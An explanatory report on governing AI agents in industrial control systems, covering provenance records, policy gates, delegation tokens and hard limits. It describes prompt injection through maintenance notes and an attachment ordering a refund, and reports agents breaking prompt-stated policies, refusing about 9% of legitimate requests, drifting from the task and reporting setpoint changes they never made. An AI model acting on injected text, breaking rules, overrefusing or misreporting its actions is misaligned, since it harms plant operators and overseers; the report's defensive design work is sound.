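# Governing AI agents in industrial operations: provenance, constraints, consensus, human review, bounded actuation and auditability

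## Industrial control systems, AI agents and the six governance properties

Factories, power grids and process plants run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Companies are beginning to connect OT to AI agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. These agents can diagnose a fault, propose a new temperature for a reactor and, in some installations, change the setting themselves. Proposals for governing them repeatedly call for six properties: known provenance, hard constraints, agreement among several checkers, human review, limits on what the agent can physically change, and records that others can audit. Each property applies at a different point between an agent's suggestion and the resulting change to the equipment.

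### Control loops and safety systems

In a tank where steam heats a liquid, a sensor measures the temperature and sends it to a controller. The controller is very often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs a fixed program and drives the equipment. The program compares the measured temperature with its target value, the setpoint, and calculates how far to open the steam valve. The valve is an actuator, a device that changes the physical process. Other actuators include motors, heaters and circuit breakers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that a typical plant contains many such control loops. Some are nested, so that a value from one loop determines the setpoint of another. The loops repeat continuously, at intervals from milliseconds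 to minutes, and the fast ones need automatic controllers because people cannot react reliably at that speed.

People work one layer up, through supervisory software. An operator watches the process on a screen and changes setpoints there, and an engineer can also change the control program. When equipment is spread over a large area, as in a pipeline or a power grid, the supervisory software is usually a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. A refinery or chemical plant on one site more often has a distributed control system (DCS). Both send setpoints down to the controllers and collect measurements, which are stored in a database called a historian. To make a tank hotter, an operator usually raises the temperature setpoint and the PLC moves the valve.

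Hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, used only to bring the plant to a safe state, in which the hazard cannot develop. If the pressure in the tank crosses a preset threshold, this system might shut off the steam regardless of what the PLC is doing. Engineers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the ordinary control system so that a failure in one could not disable the other. Some newer products let the two communicate, though according to NIST they must still meet IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems. This connection deserves more scrutiny when an AI agent is part of the control system.

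Office computing practices are also often unsuitable for OT. Rebooting a component in the middle of a process is usually unacceptable, and owners plan outages days or weeks ahead. Equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and many older devices lack encryption, password protection or error logging. Operators who want to check an agent's actions will often have to do so between the agent and the controller, because the controller lacks the capacity to run the check.

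### The Purdue levels

Engineers use the Purdue model to sort this equipment into layers, from Level 0, the physical process, to Level 5, the company's business networks. The table below follows 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, and partner agencies.

| Level | What sits there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplies data for training predictive models |
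| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Some run small pre-trained models, for example to spot a local anomaly |
| 2 | SCADA, DCS and operator screens for one process or line | Predictive models flag early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including historians | Predictive models forecast maintenance needs; some systems give operators recommendations |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | LLMs and agents improve workflows and analyse plant data together with business data |

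The divide runs between Levels 3 and 4. Most models below it are predictive models, which learn from past measurements and output a number or a category, such as a bearing's likely remaining life. LLMs typically sit above it, sometimes using data exported from the plant. A model that only receives exported data has no path back to a controller.

Vendors are now selling agents for the lower levels. One of them, XMPro, markets IndustrialClaw for the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 and describes three modes of use. In the most limited mode, the agent reads alarms and stored data and writes work orders. In supervisory mode, it proposes setpoint changes through the same SCADA or DCS path that human operators use. In the third mode, for plants that have moved their control programs into replaceable software blocks, the agent can also propose and install new control logic from an approved library.

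These are very different amounts of power. A work order has no effect until a technician acts on it, whereas a new setpoint moves the process as far as the PLC's program allows, and new logic changes the program itself. XMPro advertises the product as having a "blast radius" of zero, meaning that a fault can do no damage, but that cannot be literally true of any product that can change a setpoint.

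### What an LLM agent adds

An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses its own next step and can act on other systems through tools, such as a database query, a simulation program or a write command to the supervisory software. If the tank's low-temperature alarm goes off, an agent might query the historian, find an old repair record, run a simulation and then request a higher setpoint. The agent chooses this sequence as it works, whereas an engineer programs a PLC's entire sequence in advance. In their review *Industrial Agentic AI*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe industrial use as still at an early stage and often dependent on predefined workflows, which limits much of this freedom.

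An agent's output can also vary when its input stays the same because, as CISA and ASD's ACSC note, engineers usually build randomness into LLMs. A PLC program that starts from the same internal state and receives the same readings will do the same thing again, so engineers can learn a lot about its later behavior from a test. But an agent that responded sensibly to an alarm in one test may propose something else when the alarm recurs.

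A controller takes in numbers from known wires, whereas an agent takes in manuals, shift logs, tickets and emails. An LLM does not firmly separate information from instructions in the text it reads. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes agents in general as "blurring the lines between data and code". Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a model will read. A maintenance note that gives a tank's new pressure limit as 12 bar might be true, out of date or planted by an attacker, and the agent may act on it in all three cases.

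All of this would matter less if the agent only answered questions. An engineer can check a wrong diagnosis against a gauge and discard it, but a wrong setpoint takes effect within moments of reaching the controller, and restoring the old value does not undo a ruined batch or a cracked vessel. The effects can also spread to other facilities. NIST gives the example of a communications failure in a power grid that leaves operators unable to monitor the system, takes a large generator offline and leads to blackouts that affect refineries and water treatment. Stopping the agent can also be unsafe, since it may have opened one valve and not yet closed another. Wrong answers can still cause harm if an operator trusts them and carries them out by hand.

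### The six properties

Suppose an agent asks to raise the tank's setpoint from 80 to 84 °C. The request is only a proposed change until something carries it out. In a well-separated design, only an execution gate, a component outside the agent, can carry it out, and only after predefined checks pass.

*Provenance* is the documented origin and history of the data, models, instructions and permissions behind the proposal. For the tank, it would cover which sensor supplied the reading, which version of the model interpreted it and who gave the agent authority over this setpoint. A *constraint* is a rule that the proposed change must satisfy, such as a ban on any increase while the relief valve is out for repair. The check takes place outside the model that proposed the change. *Consensus* requires several checkers, perhaps a simulation and a second model, to agree before the change goes forward.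 In *human review*, a person judges a proposed or completed action and can stop or reverse it.

*Bounded actuation* limits which physical settings the agent can change, how far, how fast and how often. For example, the agent might be able to raise a temperature to 84 °C but never to 120 °C, regardless of any earlier decision. *Auditability* means that someone other than the system's operator can reconstruct and check the decision afterwards. It comes last in the sequence, but it requires records that start with the first sensor reading.

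Provenance and auditability are easily confused because both involve records. Provenance covers the inputs to a decision, and a gate can use it before any action is taken, for example to refuse a proposal that relies on a sensor with no calibration history. Auditability covers the whole decision, including the checks, the approval and what the equipment then did, and it requires that an outsider can access and trust the evidence. A plant can have either without the other. For example, it might sign every sensor reading but overwrite its decision logs each week, or keep a flawless log of a decision based on a document of unknown origin.

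Some writers use the term *lineage* for what connects provenance and auditability. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) uses it to mean the trace from source evidence, through an agent's proposals and people's edits, to the final record. That paper deals with data catalogs, where the trace ends at the final record, but in a plant it must continue to the physical equipment, such as a valve.

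Constraints and bounded actuation overlap more, since "never above 90 °C" could be either. A constraint is used to check one proposal against the current state of the plant, and that check can fail if somebody forgot to write the rule or the checker has stale data about the relief valve. A bound restricts the channel through which the agent acts, so it still holds after the checker has wrongly approved something. Bounds alone are too crude, because an agent could make a series of small, permitted changes to several settings that together flood a column, and only a rule about the combination would catch it.

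### Where the list comes from

Much of the vocabulary for the six properties comes from two documents from early 2026. Pieter van Schalkwyk, the chief executive of XMPro, wrote one and led the writing of the other. The properties themselves do not come from a single standard.

Pieter van Schalkwyk's essay *Beyond OpenClaw* responds to OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on a user's own computer and takes actions there. He argues that industry already had "bounded autonomy", limits on what agents may decide, and now needed "bounded actuation", limits on what they may execute. The essay puts five validation layers between the reasoning agent and the equipment. First, formal rules in the agent's own design fix what it must, may and must not do. Second, several agents must agree before a recommendation goes further. Third, the recommendation passes to a separate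 execution agent, which has a short, explicit list of capabilities and no means of finding new ones. Fourth, software checks the action against business and operating rules. Fifth, hardware interlocks that no agent can override block dangerous actions, whatever the software commands.

Constraints appear twice in this scheme. Human review is part of the plan for introducing such a system, not one of the layers. The plan's last phase is a production pilot in which people oversee every step. Provenance appears only briefly, as something the log of each action should contain.

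Parts of the essay call for caution. Van Schalkwyk says the five layers add only microseconds of delay, which is plausible for a fixed rule but not for agreement among language models, which take far longer to answer. The essay also likens XMPro's data-checking software to a plant's safety interlocks, although the essay's fifth layer, like a safety instrumented system, is valuable because it is independent of that software. Van Schalkwyk concedes that the bounded actuation layer "doesn't exist yet in any production system we've seen".

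The Digital Twin Consortium is an industry association for digital twins, which are software models that stay synchronised with real equipment. On 25 February 2026 it issued *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto* (van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, 2026), a technical brief that sets out ten "laws" for agents in safety-critical operations. Several amount to constraints: validation must be deterministic (Law 1), agents must respect physical limits (Law 2), and explicit rules must take precedence over the language model (Law 3). Law 4 separates the agent's reasoning from execution and forbids any direct path from agent to actuator. Law 5 covers emergency stop and human override, Law 6 covers connections to existing plant systems, Law 7 covers audit trails, and Law 8 covers the gradual granting of autonomy. Law 10 lets agents learn from experience but requires approval before any learned change goes live.

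The manifesto treats consensus quite differently from the essay. Its Law 9, on coordinating several agents, settles conflicts by rank, so a safety authority overrides the agents that optimise production, however many of them agree. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley even list manipulation of multi-agent consensus among the threats. The manifesto has no law on provenance and covers it only in the threat model, which calls for signed knowledge bases and an inventory of each agent's software and configuration.

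Law 1 requires identical operating conditions to produce identical validated actions, but the design does not guarantee this. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley explain that the validation and execution layer is deterministic, while the LLM's output may still vary. A deterministic validator only guarantees the same verdict on the same proposal. If the agent proposes 84 °C one day and 82 °C the next under identical conditions, and both pass, the plant will run at different temperatures. In November 2026, van Schalkwyk (2026) restated the principle more modestly, saying that an agent's reasoning is non-deterministic and the decision belongs to a deterministic layer. This is defensible if "decision" means permission to act.

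XMPro has a clear commercial interest in the manifesto, because it sells what the manifesto tells buyers to demand. The two people named as the manifesto's author and contributor also chaired the working group that produced it, and a disclaimer states that the opinions are theirs and not necessarily the consortium's. The manifesto includes a checklist for evaluating vendors and a comparison table in which general AI platforms fully meet none of twelve requirements. XMPro's website calls IndustrialClaw "the implementation of that standard", but the manifesto is a technical brief that describes a path towards becoming a standard. *Ten Laws for Trustworthy Industrial Autonomy* (van Schalkwyk, 2026), published a month after the manifesto, matches each law to a component of IndustrialClaw. This commercial interest doesn't make the requirements wrong, but a buyer should not treat the manifesto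 as independent evidence that they are sufficient or that any product meets them.

Most of the requirements are old, and that is the better argument for them. Van Schalkwyk acknowledges this in his essay, writing, "We don't need to invent new safety paradigms." Plants had separate safety systems, interlocks and layered control long before anyone connected a language model to them. NIST's 2023 guide, which predates this wave of agents, already recommends minimal user privileges, tracking of audit trails and a planned fallback from full automation to manual operation. It also includes a mechanical form of bounded actuation. PLCs and safety systems have a physical key, which NIST advises leaving in the "Run" position except while someone is programming the device.

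Work on agents outside industry has arrived at similar ideas. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) applies control when an agent is about to cause an irreversible effect, without constraining its reasoning. It describes each of the underlying techniques as well established.

The agent itself has less precedent. A PLC's program changes only when an engineer alters it, but an agent's behaviour can also change when a supplier updates the model or somebody rewords the standing text in its prompts. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley would put both kinds of change through management of change, the formal procedure plants already use to approve alterations to their control systems.

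## Provenance: where data, models and authority come from

A request to raise the tank's setpoint from 80 to 84 °C depends on a temperature reading, knowledge of how the tank behaves, a specific version of a language model and someone's permission to change the setpoint. Any of these can be wrong, out of date or forged even when the request looks sensible. The execution gate can take this into account only if it has a record of where each one came from.

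### A common format for recording origins

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, defines a general format for such records with three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a reading, a file or a valve. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent's activity. People, companies and ordinary programs can all be agents here, so the word covers much more than LLM agents.

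A low reading from the tank might turn into a recommendation like this:

| Entity | Activity that produced it | What the activity used | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of 76 °C at 14:03 | Sampling the sensor | The sensor's electrical signal | PLC |
| Heat loss over the past ten minutes | Calculation | This reading, earlier readings, the steam flow | Historian software |
| Recommendation to raise the setpoint to 84 °C | A call to the language model | The heat loss, a page of the operating manual | LLM agent, on behalf of the shift engineer |

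PROV defines named links between the rows. For example, the heat loss *was derived from* the reading, and the LLM agent *acted on behalf of* the engineer. An investigator can follow these links back from a bad recommendation to the sensor, or forward from a faulty sensor to every recommendation that relied on it.

W3C warns that a process can use something without deriving its result from it, as when a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. This is a serious problem with language models, because software can log that a manual page was in the prompt but not whether it affected the answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for LLM agents, suggests labelling each link by whether the system recorded it during the run, a person or model inferred it afterwards, or the agent reported it itself. The survey also includes links for evidence that supports or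 contradicts a claim, whereas PROV's core links cover only what went into a conclusion, not whether the evidence justified it.

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended the format to LLM agents in *PROV-AGENT*, adding types for the prompt, the model and its settings, each model call and the response. They applied it to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the coming layers, an analysis program scores those settings, and an LLM picks one. Each decision feeds into the next and a print can have thousands of layers, so an early mistake can affect many later layers. Because the records are all in one graph, a researcher can trace a bad value to its source and find which later results it affected. The work was still a demonstration, since the live connection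 between the sensors and the simulation was under development.

### Measurements, signatures and freshness

The record for a measurement should name the sensor, its address in the controller, its unit and scale, the time of the reading and the last calibration. Ideally, the sensor signs the reading. But many older devices have no encryption, so the first signature often has to come from a gateway computer further along. If someone tampers with the wiring or the controller before the gateway, the gateway will still sign the false value.

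A digital signature relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the data changes. The signer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) explains how little hashes, signatures and timestamps prove, since a false record can pass all three checks. A matching hash shows that the stored record is the same as the one originally hashed. A valid signature shows that the record was signed with a particular key. A timestamp from an outside service shows that the record existed by a certain time, although the event may have happened much earlier.

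A signature can prove which sensor a reading came from, but not that the reading is correct. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a test plant in South Korea that produces very dry air of the kind used in industrial dry rooms. One of its dew-point sensors reads high, so nobody uses it for judgments. Its relative humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%, which is where the plant mostly runs. In one incident, a humidity reading held at 0% triggered a cascade of stops. The record therefore needs to include each sensor's known faults as well as its signature, and the gate still needs to compare important readings with other measurements.

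A signature also stays valid after the reading it covers is out of date, so an attacker who copied yesterday's signed reading of 76 °C can send it again today. A gate can guard against this by requiring a timestamp and a sequence number, and by refusing any reading that is too old or that it has already seen. The age limit depends on the process. A temperature reading from a large, slow tank may still be fine after ten minutes, when a pressure reading from a small reactor may be useless. Permissions need similar limits. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for linking the security controls around LLM agents, uses short-lived credentials that work at only one destination and can't be replayed.

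Signing each step separately can also miss errors introduced between steps. If the PLC signs a reading of 76 °C and the agent signs a recommendation that quotes it as 67 °C, both signatures are valid. *CONTINUITY* addresses this by checking the links between steps as well as the steps themselves, including whether the value that leaves one step is the value that enters the next.

A signed chain of this kind must still provide good evidence for a claim such as "the tank is too cold". *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) puts an evaluation between the observations and the claim, covering where the evidence came from, whether it applies to the current configuration, what it leaves out and whether several items share a common cause. Two temperature readings that pass through the same faulty converter count as one piece of evidence, however many signatures they carry.

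These records can only influence an action if they exist before it happens. *Janus* (2026) enforces that order for LLM agents by holding an action back until the decision permitting it has been saved to an append-only log. Its gate decides using only the contents of that log.

### Knowledge about the plant

An agent also relies on drawings, manuals, control logic and operators' experience. The record for each should include its source system, its version and who approved it. The engineer who approves a change to the plant's configuration is the natural person to sign the record. Without such a record, an agent may reason correctly from information about the plant that is out of date or was never accurate.

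*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that two engineers at the turbine maker GE Vernova built to help staff trace why a gas turbine shut down. Their first version used an AI model that reads images to reconstruct the control logic from a 6,979-page PDF, the format in which engineers usually exchanged it. Individual pages looked plausible, but over the whole document only 51% of the connections the model extracted were real, and later stages of the system did not recheck them. The errors were partly due to the PDF. Its labels did not consistently match the controller's internal names, and connections that crossed from one page to another were lost.

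The team then asked controls engineers where the PDF came from and learned that the engineering software could export the same logic directly as a table. The export loaded in under 10 seconds, while the image model had taken 3.1 hours on four high-end processors. The system now in use at two power plants builds its map of the logic from this export and rebuilds it after each configuration change, so its evidence traces back to one known version. Fu and Gabriel did not measure how many real connections the image model missed, so its results may have been worse than the 51% suggests. A better model would presumably misread fewer pages, but it still couldn't recover names that the printout didn't contain.

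Joo and Kim went further and recorded what each piece of plant knowledge depends on. Their "ontology tower" is a map of a single equipment system, with 162 nodes joined by 217 links:

| Kind of node | Number | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | 42 | Named points in the control system, such as temperatures and setpoints |
| Assumptions | 34 | Things the operators believe but have not measured |
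| Bindings | 33 | The controller address, unit and scale behind a tag |
| Knowledge nodes | 24 | Lessons from operation, automatic logic and operating limits |
| Derived quantities | 16 | Values calculated from measurements |
| Plant elements | 13 | The equipment itself |

Software computes each node's level in the tower from its declared dependencies. A node with no dependencies is at level 0, and any other node is one level above its highest dependency. The derived quantities are at levels 1 to 4, and each has a formula, a unit, its inputs and links to the assumptions behind it.

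One assumption is that the atmospheric pressure is 1013 hPa. Four derived quantities depend on it, including the humidity ratio, which is the mass of water vapour per kilogram of dry air. For very dry air, this ratio is almost inversely proportional to the pressure, so if the real pressure were 2% lower, the calculated ratio would be about 2% too low. The plant's main measure of energy use is calculated from the humidity ratio, so it would also be wrong. Two other assumptions, about flow sensors, affect six quantities. When somebody finds that an assumption is false, they can use the links to identify exactly which values to recalculate. The links can't be used to detect a false assumption, so somebody still has to measure the pressure.

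Joo and Kim also tested whether plant knowledge helps agents avoid mistakes. They built nine tasks from the plant's records and gave them to four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each task had a trap, the most plausible wrong conclusion. In one task, the drying unit's own automatic control had stopped it twice outside its schedule, and the trap was to conclude that the unit had a fault.

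The models avoided the trap in 60.5% of trials when they had only the names, units and quality flags from the plant's display. Adding about 45,000 characters of text drawn from the tower raised this to 80.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is wide, from 3 to 38 percentage points, because there were only nine tasks. The gain was concentrated in tasks whose answers the text contained. Avoidance rose by 45 to 70 points in three of those, but changed by +13 and −3 points in two tasks about incidents whose lessons were missing from the text. The most basic provenance, named points with units in place of raw controller addresses and numbers, made the biggest difference, raising avoidance by 54.6 points.

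The assumption links, the tower's most distinctive feature, are still untested. The text given to the models did not include the 16 derived quantities or their assumptions, and none of the tasks needed them.

The experiment also showed a conflict between accuracy and traceability. When an agent looks up individual nodes in the tower, the log shows which node it read before making a claim, but if the same knowledge is in a long prompt, nobody can tell which passage it used. However, the models' average score for the whole task was 0.777 with the prompt and only 0.638 with the lookup tools. The largest model did about equally well with both, while the smallest fell from 0.737 with the prompt to 0.407 with the tools and often gave no answer. A plant that has to run a small model on its own computers may therefore have to give up some traceability. Asking the agent for its sources is a poor substitute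 for the log, because in live runs on the same plant, agents sometimes reported setpoint changes they had never made.

### The model and its software

For software, the usual record is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a nested list of a program's components. The US agency CISA and 17 partner agencies updated the recommended contents in July 2026. Unlike the 2021 version, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) includes a hash for each component and a signature from the list's author. The list's author and each component's producer have separate entries because they may differ. When a vulnerability is found in a library, an operator with an SBOM can check whether the plant's agent contains that library without waiting for the supplier to answer.

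An SBOM for a language model needs further entries. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of entries for AI systems in May, in seven groups covering the SBOM itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. The model entries include a hash of the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and a description of any earlier model it was built from. The dataset entries include the sources, how the data was collected and labelled, and how any synthetic data was made.

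*Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI* (Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh, 2026) lists some of the attacks that make provenance checks necessary. Attackers can alter a model's weights, publish malicious adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) or give a harmful software package a name that resembles a trusted one. Checking a hash can reveal whether weights have changed since the supplier computed the hash. It gives no protection if the supplier's version was already harmful, or if an engineer installed the wrong package and recorded its hash.

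A plant can compute the hash itself if it runs the model on its own hardware, but usually not if it uses the model over the internet, because the supplier keeps the weights. Under the G7 list, authors without access to the file should mark the hash as unknown. The operator then has to rely on the supplier's version number and trust the supplier to report truthfully when the model changed.

The G7 list is voluntary. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an entry for a system's level of autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules instead. This is a significant gap for industrial use because an agent that writes reports and an agent that changes setpoints could have identical lists. An SBOM describes what is installed, not what happened in a particular run, so an operator also needs a record like the one in *PROV-AGENT*, with the prompt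 and settings for each call.

### When a model reads data as instructions

Prompt injection is a provenance failure because nothing in the model's input reliably marks which words came from the operator and which came from a contractor's maintenance note. Labels such as "the following is only data" are also text, and the model may not follow them. A signature on the note wouldn't help either, because it would only confirm that the contractor's account sent it.

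The problem gets worse when one agent passes text to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of a government complaints system in which an attachment contains an instruction to issue a refund. One agent summarises the attachment for a second agent. The second agent receives the instruction as part of the first agent's message, with no sign that it came from an attachment rather than from the official in charge.

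Their remedy is a header on every message that records which agent sent it, what kind of source the instruction came from, how many handoffs it has been through and which permission it relies on. The header must stay attached when messages are summarised. MCP and A2A, the two main protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, do not carry this information, so whoever deploys the system has to add it. Software outside the model should set the source label, because a model misled by an attacker can't be trusted to label its own output. If a summary mixes an operator's request with a contractor's note, the safe choice is to give the whole summary the less trusted label.

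A plant can't ignore untrusted text, because a maintenance note may be the only evidence that a relief valve is out for repair. The gate needs to let a note support a claim about the plant without letting it authorise an action. The same records help after an incident, when, as Brömme points out, an organisation may need to reconstruct which outside text an agent read, what instructions it contained, what checks took place and what the agent did next.

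### Permission to act

A permission record should include who granted the permission, to whom, for which actions, within what limits and until when. The person or agent granting the permission signs it. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each permission is a signed token with an expiry time and a hash of the token it came from, and every chain of tokens must begin with a human user. Without this chain, a gate can confirm that an agent made a request but not that anyone with authority wanted it.

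Suppose an engineer allows a coordinating agent to set a tank's temperature anywhere between 78 and 86 °C. The coordinator asks a second agent to find out why the tank is cold and a third to adjust the temperature. The second agent only needs to read data, so it should not get write permission. In general, a delegate's permissions must be a subset of its delegator's. If Aₖ is the set of permissions after k handoffs, then Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ.

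*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that under this rule no agent in a chain can end up with more authority than the original grant. No single handoff can add permissions or remove obligations, so by induction no series of handoffs can either. The proof's assumptions are difficult to meet. The token must list the actual permissions, because a role name such as "operator" may carry different permissions in different systems. The component that enforces the token must be able to evaluate those permissions. Delegates that share an allowance must also draw on a common balance. Otherwise, if the engineer allows a total rise of 4 °C per hour and the coordinator gives two agents 4 °C each, every token can look valid while the tank's temperature rises by 8 °C in an hour.

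According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), the standard web method for exchanging one access token for another can record who acted for whom, but does not itself narrow the permissions at each step. Several recent designs do, including *AGENTCAP* (2026). In *AGENTCAP*, each delegator signs the token it passes on, and the system checks the whole chain, from the last token back to the first, for invalid signatures, expanded permissions and revoked tokens. It never reuses an earlier result, so a permission that the engineer withdrew a minute ago no longer works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that the agreement among such designs reflects a small number of early sources and is not yet a settled consensus.

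In the complaints example, the injection succeeds, but this rule stops the refund without any software having to recognise the attack. The last agent asks for the refund tool and the right to pay up to 5,000 rupees. The agent delegating to it holds neither, so the handoff grants only the right to update the case. The record shows the removed permissions, the untrusted source of the instruction and a token that expires after 900 seconds.

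Darapaneni and colleagues also estimated how much the rule reduces the risk of excess authority over a long chain. They assumed that at each handoff an agent has an 8% chance of requesting more authority than its delegator has. If nothing stops such requests, the chance that the final action falls outside the original permission is 1 − (1 − 0.08)ᵏ after k handoffs, or 8% after one and 48.7% after eight. A check at each handoff that catches 95% of excess requests would lower the eight-handoff figure to 3.16%. A further check on the final action that catches 90% of what remains would lower it to 0.32%.

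The inputs are illustrative, not measured. Darapaneni and colleagues simulated 20,000 tasks for each chain length and got nearly the same numbers, but this only confirms the arithmetic. The formula treats handoffs as independent, which would be wrong if one attacker controlled the text the whole chain reads. It also uses the same catch rate at every handoff, although the one from a person to the first agent probably gets more care than one between two agents. The estimate is still useful for comparing designs, and it gives a good reason to keep chains short.

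The model includes a second kind of error, drift, in which agents gradually reinterpret the task without asking for extra authority. After eight handoffs, drift affected 34% of tasks, and neither check reduced it. For example, an engineer might ask for the tank to be kept warm enough that its contents stay liquid, but after several summaries the last agent might be trying to save steam. If that agent lowered the setpoint to 78 °C, every signature would be valid and the change would be within the range the engineer allowed.

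## Constraints: rules a proposed action must satisfy

Whether 78 °C is a sensible setpoint depends on what is in the tank today. A constraint can account for that, unlike a permission record.

### Limits, obligations, permissions and preferences

Plant rules differ in how much choice they leave an agent. A *hard limit*, such as "never heat the tank above 90 °C", has no exceptions. A *permission* states what an agent may do and when, such as choosing any setpoint from 78 to 86 °C in normal operation. A *preference*, such as using less steam, only helps choose among proposals that satisfy the other rules.

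An *obligation* requires something to happen. Some obligations are conditions on a proposal, such as confirming that the relief valve works before any temperature increase, and a gate can check these. Others apply even when no one has proposed anything, such as opening a vent when the pressure reaches 8 bar. A gate that only checks proposals can't enforce that, so the PLC or the safety instrumented system has to open the vent.

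If software includes a hard limit in the same weighted score as the preferences, a large enough saving in steam can outweigh the limit. If an engineer writes a preference as a hard limit, the gate may block the only available repair.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it in the prompt, and the model usually but not always follows it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends hard enforcement for any policy precise enough to allow it.

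*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's compliance with a policy depends on having the policy in its prompt. The agent received requests designed to make it break the policy in simulated business software. Without the policy in its prompt, it carried out violating calls in over 98% of these episodes. With the policy, the figure fell to 13–15%, and the agent also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Every violation used a tool the agent was allowed to use, so a list of approved tools would have stopped none of them. A gate has to check the values in the request and the state of the system as well as the tool.

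Results also vary widely between models. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), rules in the prompt reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% overall, but the rate for individual models ranged from 25% to 85%. Violations persisted partly because models lacked information. For example, a model can't obey a ban on heating during relief valve repairs if its context doesn't include the valve's status. Compliance also depends on how a rule is worded. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash complied with a firmly worded rule 100% of the time, but only 34% of the time when the rule mentioned a low penalty. With a high penalty, compliance returned to 100%. The paper's explanation is that stating a penalty makes breaking the rule an option with a known consequence, instead of something forbidden.

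Moving a check out of the prompt helps only if the check can detect what the agent is doing. *ActPlane* (2026) compared ways to enforce 38 rules from software projects. Checks in the operating system caught 77.2% of violations, while an LLM filter, fixed text patterns applied to each tool call, and a system that tracks information flow between tools each caught 34–40%. In a plant, a rule attached to the "write setpoint" command could similarly miss a change made through a recipe file.

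Shang and colleagues also trained a separate model as a guard, which let violations through in about 8% of the hostile episodes. Such a guard could be useful for policies that nobody has turned into code, but that rate is far too high for a hard limit.

### One rule in three forms

In plain language, a rule for the tank might be: "Do not raise the temperature setpoint unless the relief valve is in service." As a logical condition on any proposed change *a*, it becomes:

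Raises(*a*) ∧ ¬InService(valve) ⇒ Deny(*a*)

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for turning such conditions into rules that software can run. Each rule has an event that triggers it, conditions to check and an action to take:

```
rule @no_heating_without_relief
trigger
    set_temperature
check
    raises_setpoint
    !relief_valve_in_service
enforce
    stop
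end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". An engineer can read this rule easily, but most of the effort goes into writing the function behind `relief_valve_in_service`, which has to find the valve's true status. Instead of `stop`, a rule can refer the decision to a person, trigger a preset action or prompt the model to reconsider, which returns the decision to the model.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use an older language, Datalog, in which the same rule takes one line:

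```
Deny(a) :- RaisesSetpoint(a), not InService(relief_valve).
```

Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If the valve's record is missing, the software treats the valve as out of service and blocks the increase. If an engineer had instead written `OutForRepair(relief_valve)` as the second condition, which sounds nearly the same in English, a missing record would not trigger the denial. Safety rules should therefore require evidence that the protection works.

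Datalog rules can also follow provenance chains of any length. Palumbo and colleagues use this to block an email that depends, even indirectly, on both an untrusted document and a secret file. A plant could use the same technique to refuse a setpoint change supported only by a contractor's note.

### From request to verdict

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a gate for business agents. Applied to the tank, its procedure would run as follows:

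1. The agent submits a structured request with its identity, the operation (raise the setpoint from 80 to 84 °C), the equipment, the purpose and the supporting evidence.
2. The gate collects the current state from trusted sources, including the temperature, the operating mode and the status of the relief valve.
3. It finds every rule that applies to this request in this state.
4. It combines the results into a verdict of allow, deny or review by a person.
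5. It returns the verdict with the matching rules and the reason, such as "no current inspection record for the relief valve", and saves them.

If any matching rule denies a request, the gate denies it, even if other rules permit it. Otherwise, the gate sends the request to review if a rule calls for review, if required evidence is missing or if no rule matches. It allows all other requests. Because denials take priority, reordering the rules can't change a verdict. Sending unmatched requests to review also prevents unfamiliar actions from being allowed by default. Palumbo and colleagues also give denials priority, but they let each operator choose the verdict when no rule matches, and "allow" would be a poor choice for a plant.

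Evidence is counted by type, so ten weak documents can't replace one approved change record. A small statistical model scores whether each piece of evidence is good enough to count, but the final decision then uses fixed logic.

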